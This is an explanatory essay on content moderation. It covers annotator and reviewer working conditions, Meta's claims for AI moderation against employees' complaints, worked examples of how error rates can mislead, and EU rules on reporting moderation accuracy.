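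Asking people to reconsider a hostile message before they post it is milder than removing it and has had some success. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation of such a prompt on Twitter, in which users deleted 9% of the offensive tweets and revised 22%.

Warner and colleagues explored a more intrusive version, a phone keyboard that would score messages for toxicity as people typed. They held four online workshops in the winter of 2021–22, each with a different group: five early-career researchers in human–computer interaction, four experts on cyberbullying and online hate, five moderators of online communities, and four people who regretted having sent harmful messages. Each group discussed how harmful some example messages were, then designed the keyboard's response.

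Participants listed context the keyboard would not have. The same insult may be affectionate between friends but hostile from a stranger. Hundreds of people can harass someone by sending three messages each, none of them hateful on its own. One expert argued that a filter should not treat "men are trash" and "women are trash" alike, because the second has centuries of misogyny behind it.

Workshop participants also thought of ways to abuse the keyboard. Someone could treat a high score as proof that an attack would hurt, or compete with friends for the highest score. Others could reword a message until its score fell and then send it. A team that heard this in a workshop could drop the visible score before writing any code. Nobody built the keyboard, so the workshops did not show how common these misuses would be.

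Developers can also practise seeing a product from a user's point of view. In *PerspectiveCoach*, Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2026) had 18 front-end developers read a user's post about the online harassment of Muslim women and restate the user's concern in their own words, with feedback from a chatbot. Their restatements became more faithful over several attempts, and many said the exercise had broadened their perspective. The study did not observe their later work, so it is unclear whether the exercise changed how any of them designed products.

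### Guidance without enforcement

Annotators may have to read threats, slurs and accounts of violence, and they depend on the task's designer to warn them in advance. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who had posted such tasks on crowdsourcing platforms. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in academia, and 17 had designed tasks involving hate speech.

The designers had no shared standard for when a task needed a warning. One assumed that crowd workers were already used to offensive material from the internet. Another agreed on limits with colleagues after reviewing the content, and a third considered what proportion of it was negative. Some stated plainly that a task contained hate speech, while others only hinted at it.

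Some companies had written rules on informing workers, but designers described little enforcement. One designer said there "would be no consequences" for ignoring the rules. Only one described a department that checked every part of a task before launch. Another had received a template from a supervisor and reused its warning unchanged. In academia, ethics boards had exempted all seven designers' projects from the stricter rules for research on people and did not check on the projects once they were under way.

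These accounts show that guidance can reach a designer and still change very little. They don't show how often this happens, because the sample was small and all but one of the designers lived in the United States. Designers who care little about workers' welfare may also have been less likely to volunteer. If so, typical practice is worse than the study suggests.

Annotators have even less say. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli and colleagues reported on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images. They found that the interests of clients and managers strongly shaped the labels, and that annotators mostly took the given categories for granted. The study did not cover moderation, but the same could easily happen there. A team that recruits AAE speakers gains nothing from their knowledge if the client requires them to mark certain words as offensive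 regardless of context.

Prescriptive annotation is designed to override annotators' judgement, so overriding it is not always a fault. The danger is that annotators who notice a bad rule have no way to get it changed.

Staff at large platforms describe similar obstacles. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held six online workshops with 33 specialists from technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations. A former Facebook product manager said performance reviews rewarded new features more than the slow, essential work with outsourced reviewers. A journalist pointed out that people in the United States write most of the policies, although most users live elsewhere.

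Blackwell has worked for several of these companies and mainly invited people she already knew, partly so that they could speak safely. Most participants were Western, white and highly educated, and outsourced reviewers were largely absent. The workshops took place in June and July 2022, before platforms began replacing reviewers with large language models, so they are better evidence of long-standing incentives than of current practice.

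### Pay, warnings and the freedom to stop

Annotators are owed decent working conditions even if those conditions don't improve their labels. Researchers have documented burnout, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder among people who review disturbing material. Crowd workers usually face these risks without the counselling or training that some employers provide.

For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held individual design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three employees of crowdsourcing platforms. Participants described an ideal warning, then criticised mock-ups that varied in how specific the warning was and how much control it gave them. The individual sessions let workers speak freely without a client present.

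Workers wanted to know what a task contained before accepting it, but several designers feared that a clear warning would put people off. One platform employee suggested giving a probability, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of harmful content. This could mislead workers if the figure referred to each post, because in a task with 200 posts, a 1% chance per post means an 87% chance of seeing at least one such post (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

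Even a good warning cannot prepare everyone, so workers also need to be able to stop. One worker found part of a task very stressful but felt they had to finish it. In the earlier interviews, a designer told workers that they could leave at any time without harm to their standing, but did not pay those who left. Several workers asked for partial payment, and at least one designer agreed and would still have used the unfinished work.

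Pay was harder to agree on. One worker earned $12.50 an hour for such tasks, and four suggested rates of $30 to $50. A designer proposed that platforms charge 2–5% more for the tasks. If the worker received the full 5%, $12.50 an hour would rise to about $13.13.

Some designers objected that higher pay would tempt people into tasks that might harm them. That is a real risk, but low pay creates a similar pressure, because people who are short of money cannot afford to turn work down. Paying people who stop partway through a task for the time they have already spent would reduce the pressure in both cases.

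The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and most joined through referrals. The study therefore provides little evidence about the lower-wage countries to which platforms have outsourced much of their moderation.

### Do poor conditions cause poor labels?

The evidence that rushed or distressed people label badly is more limited than one might expect, and it differs for each condition.

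The evidence on time pressure consists of testimony. A former TikTok process manager told Blackwell's workshop that reviewers cut corners to meet productivity targets, which leads to mistakes. Another participant said that missing context makes decisions difficult even under a good policy, and that reviewers often have to decide very quickly. Both accounts are credible, but neither is supported by error rates at different speeds.

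The evidence on distress is one designer's impression, reported in *Locating Risk*. The designer recalled that workers gave more short, vague answers when they had not been adequately warned, and suggested that people asked to describe a traumatic memory may write a single word to avoid reliving it. The study did not measure this difference, and the designer's impression concerns only written answers. An upset annotator who only has to choose a label might pick the quickest one, or might judge the post as accurately as before.

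Warnings could also affect labels by changing who does the work. If members of a targeted group make up 20% of the available annotators, and a warning leads half of them to decline the task, compared with 10% of everyone else, their share falls to 10 / (10 + 72), or about 12%. The chance that a random panel of three includes at least one of them falls from 49% to 32%. Neither study measured this effect, but some designers considered it. One avoided the platform's screening tools so as not to exclude marginalised people. A fairer solution is to warn everyone and recruit more people from the group.

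Several designers worried that a detailed warning would bias the answers. The labelling experiments with dialect and race priming make this plausible. A team could test this by randomly giving workers either a general or a detailed warning and comparing their labels for the same posts.

The best available figures concern reviewer training. Meta estimates how much of what people see on its platforms breaks each rule by having a sample of content labelled. Its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviews were organised, which affected the labels. If that is right, these changes raised the estimate by about half, though users may have been posting no more nudity than before.

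Meta did not randomly assign the training, and it has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to a real increase in nudity. The figures don't measure pay or distress. A platform could test time pressure properly by giving randomly chosen reviewers longer for each post, then having experts check a sample of decisions from both groups. It should report the results separately for posts in unfamiliar dialects, where extra time might help most.

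### Meta's figures and its employees' complaints

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would gradually introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It said the new systems worked in the languages of 98% of people online, while it had previously covered about 80 languages. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed existing methods, and to test for bias.

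Meta had automated about half of its reviews by June and aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*.

TikTok has moved in the same direction. In August 2025 it put hundreds of moderation jobs in the United Kingdom at risk, and said that automated systems made about 85% of its removals. That figure does not measure how many of the removals were correct.

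Meta told the Financial Times that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. In November, it gave the Guardian the same two figures as results of its "latest tests". But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts what employees told the Guardian: the systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that they should have left up. Some teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

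Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while some users fare much worse. Suppose reviewers make 10,000 decisions, 9,000 of them about posts in English, and are wrong 10% of the time in every language. An AI system making the same decisions is wrong 7.5% of the time in English and 19.5% in other languages. Total errors would fall from 1,000 to 870, but errors in other languages would rise from 100 to 195.

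| Posts | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | AI system's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 900 | 675 |
| Other languages | 1,000 | 100 | 195 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

In this invented example, the system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but almost twice as many in other languages. Meta's systems may have improved in every language or become worse in some, and the published average is compatible with both.

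It is also unclear whether "fewer mistakes" refers to the number of wrong removals or to their share of all removals. A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors in total. If automation allowed Meta to check twice as many posts, it would make 74% more mistakes even with a 13% lower error rate per decision (2 × 0.87 = 1.74).

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Because the two models may classify the same content differently, tests of one are poor evidence about the other.

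The employees' account has its own weaknesses. The employees are unnamed, journalists chose which of them to quote, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs to a system have reason to dislike it. They also see complaints and failures more often than correct decisions. But their claim about languages is specific enough to check, and Meta has the data. It could publish how the system compares with human reviewers in each language, how many posts were tested, and who decided the right answers.

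### What "less than 0.1%" means

Meta began publishing a worldwide measure of its mistakes in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), reporting that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

The same mistakes make up a much larger share of removals. Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, reports that Meta's precision in that quarter was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so up to one in ten removals on Facebook and about one in eight on Instagram may have been wrong. These rates matter more than the 0.1% to users whose posts are removed.

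Neither measure shows which groups the mistakes affect. If a community wrote 1% of all posts and Meta wrongly removed a tenth of them, those removals would amount to 0.1% of all posts. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals, yet Meta could still report an overall rate below 0.1%.

Meta also plans to use AI to help estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. This could make the estimates cheaper and more consistent. But if the measuring system and the system that removes posts both miss the same kinds of abuse, the estimates will understate how much remains.

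### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small companies, to report at least once a year on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible error rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down these indicators by official EU language. They must also state how many people moderate in each language, their qualifications, and the training and support they receive.

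These duties apply directly to moderation systems. They took effect for the largest platforms in 2023 and for others in February 2024. They have also influenced companies' voluntary reporting. In 2026, Meta moved its integrity reports to a twice-yearly schedule, partly to match the EU's.

Settling the dispute between Meta and its employees would require error rates for each language, but the EU's breakdown covers only 24 languages. It could reveal a high error rate in Polish or Portuguese, but not in Turkish or Swahili. It would also miss differences within a language. Errors on AAE posts would be averaged into the figure for English, and errors on Brazilian posts would be left out because the figures cover only the EU.

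The Act does not prescribe a formula for accuracy, and choosing a convenient one can reverse how two languages rank on moderation accuracy. Suppose a platform counts a removal as an error only if the user appeals and wins. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone who appeals was wrongly moderated and wins.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 500 | 1,000 |
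| Share of wrongly moderated users who appeal | 40% | 10% |
| Successful appeals | 200 | 100 |
| Reported error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Actual error rate | 5% | 10% |

The platform makes twice as many mistakes in language B, but its report shows half as many. Rechecking a random sample of removals would avoid this problem, as long as the reviewers understood the language and its dialects.

The Act also requires platforms to let users complain, and platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone. They must give users reasons for a removal and say whether they used automation. These reasons go into a public database, so researchers can count how often platforms cite hate speech or rely on software. The database does not contain the posts themselves, so researchers cannot use it to judge whether the removals were right.

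### The AI Act's data rules

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with biased data but applies less to moderation. It requires developers of high-risk systems to use suitably representative data and examine it for bias. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not deciding which posts a platform carries, so these rules will not cover an ordinary moderation filter whenever they take effect. If a company used a similar classifier to screen job applicants by their posts, it would probably have to comply.

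The Act also addresses the conflict between privacy and fairness. It lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. Before the EU amended the Act in 2026, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. A platform with this permission could compare its false positive rates for different ethnic groups more reliably than by guessing ethnicity from dialect. However, the permission does not require the platform to make this comparison or publish the results.

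### Evidence from disputed cases

Courts can demand explanations for particular mistakes, which averages do not provide. Wallace reports that the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of restricting its posts before the October 2026 election. The country's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two remaining candidates equally or pay up to 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied favouring either candidate and blamed technical errors. It also gave the court a list of 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever its software restricted a campaign's advertising account.

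Prosecutors objected that the errors had differed between the candidates and that Meta had not fully explained how its AI treated content about each. In one case during the campaign, Meta's automatic translation changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Lula's opponent. This fits the employees' complaint about nuance outside English, although a translation tool is not a moderation classifier. Both campaigns, which had a political interest in alleging bias, said that Meta had treated them unfairly.

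Outsiders have trouble checking companies' explanations for their moderation decisions. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A spokesman first blamed unusually high activity, then said the next day that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. The second explanation may be correct, but the organisers could not have checked it themselves.

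The Oversight Board offers a slower route that does not require a lawsuit. It can order Meta to restore a post, but its policy recommendations are not binding. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 of them. It says it has committed to implementing 80% or exploring whether it can, so that figure includes recommendations it may still reject.

In 2026 the Board published its paper on human rights and language models in moderation. It is also reviewing, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts. The Board can examine a disputed post, including its language and political context, in far more depth than a transparency report provides. But it hears very few of the cases users submit and selects them for their importance, so its decisions can show that a system makes a certain kind of mistake but not how often.
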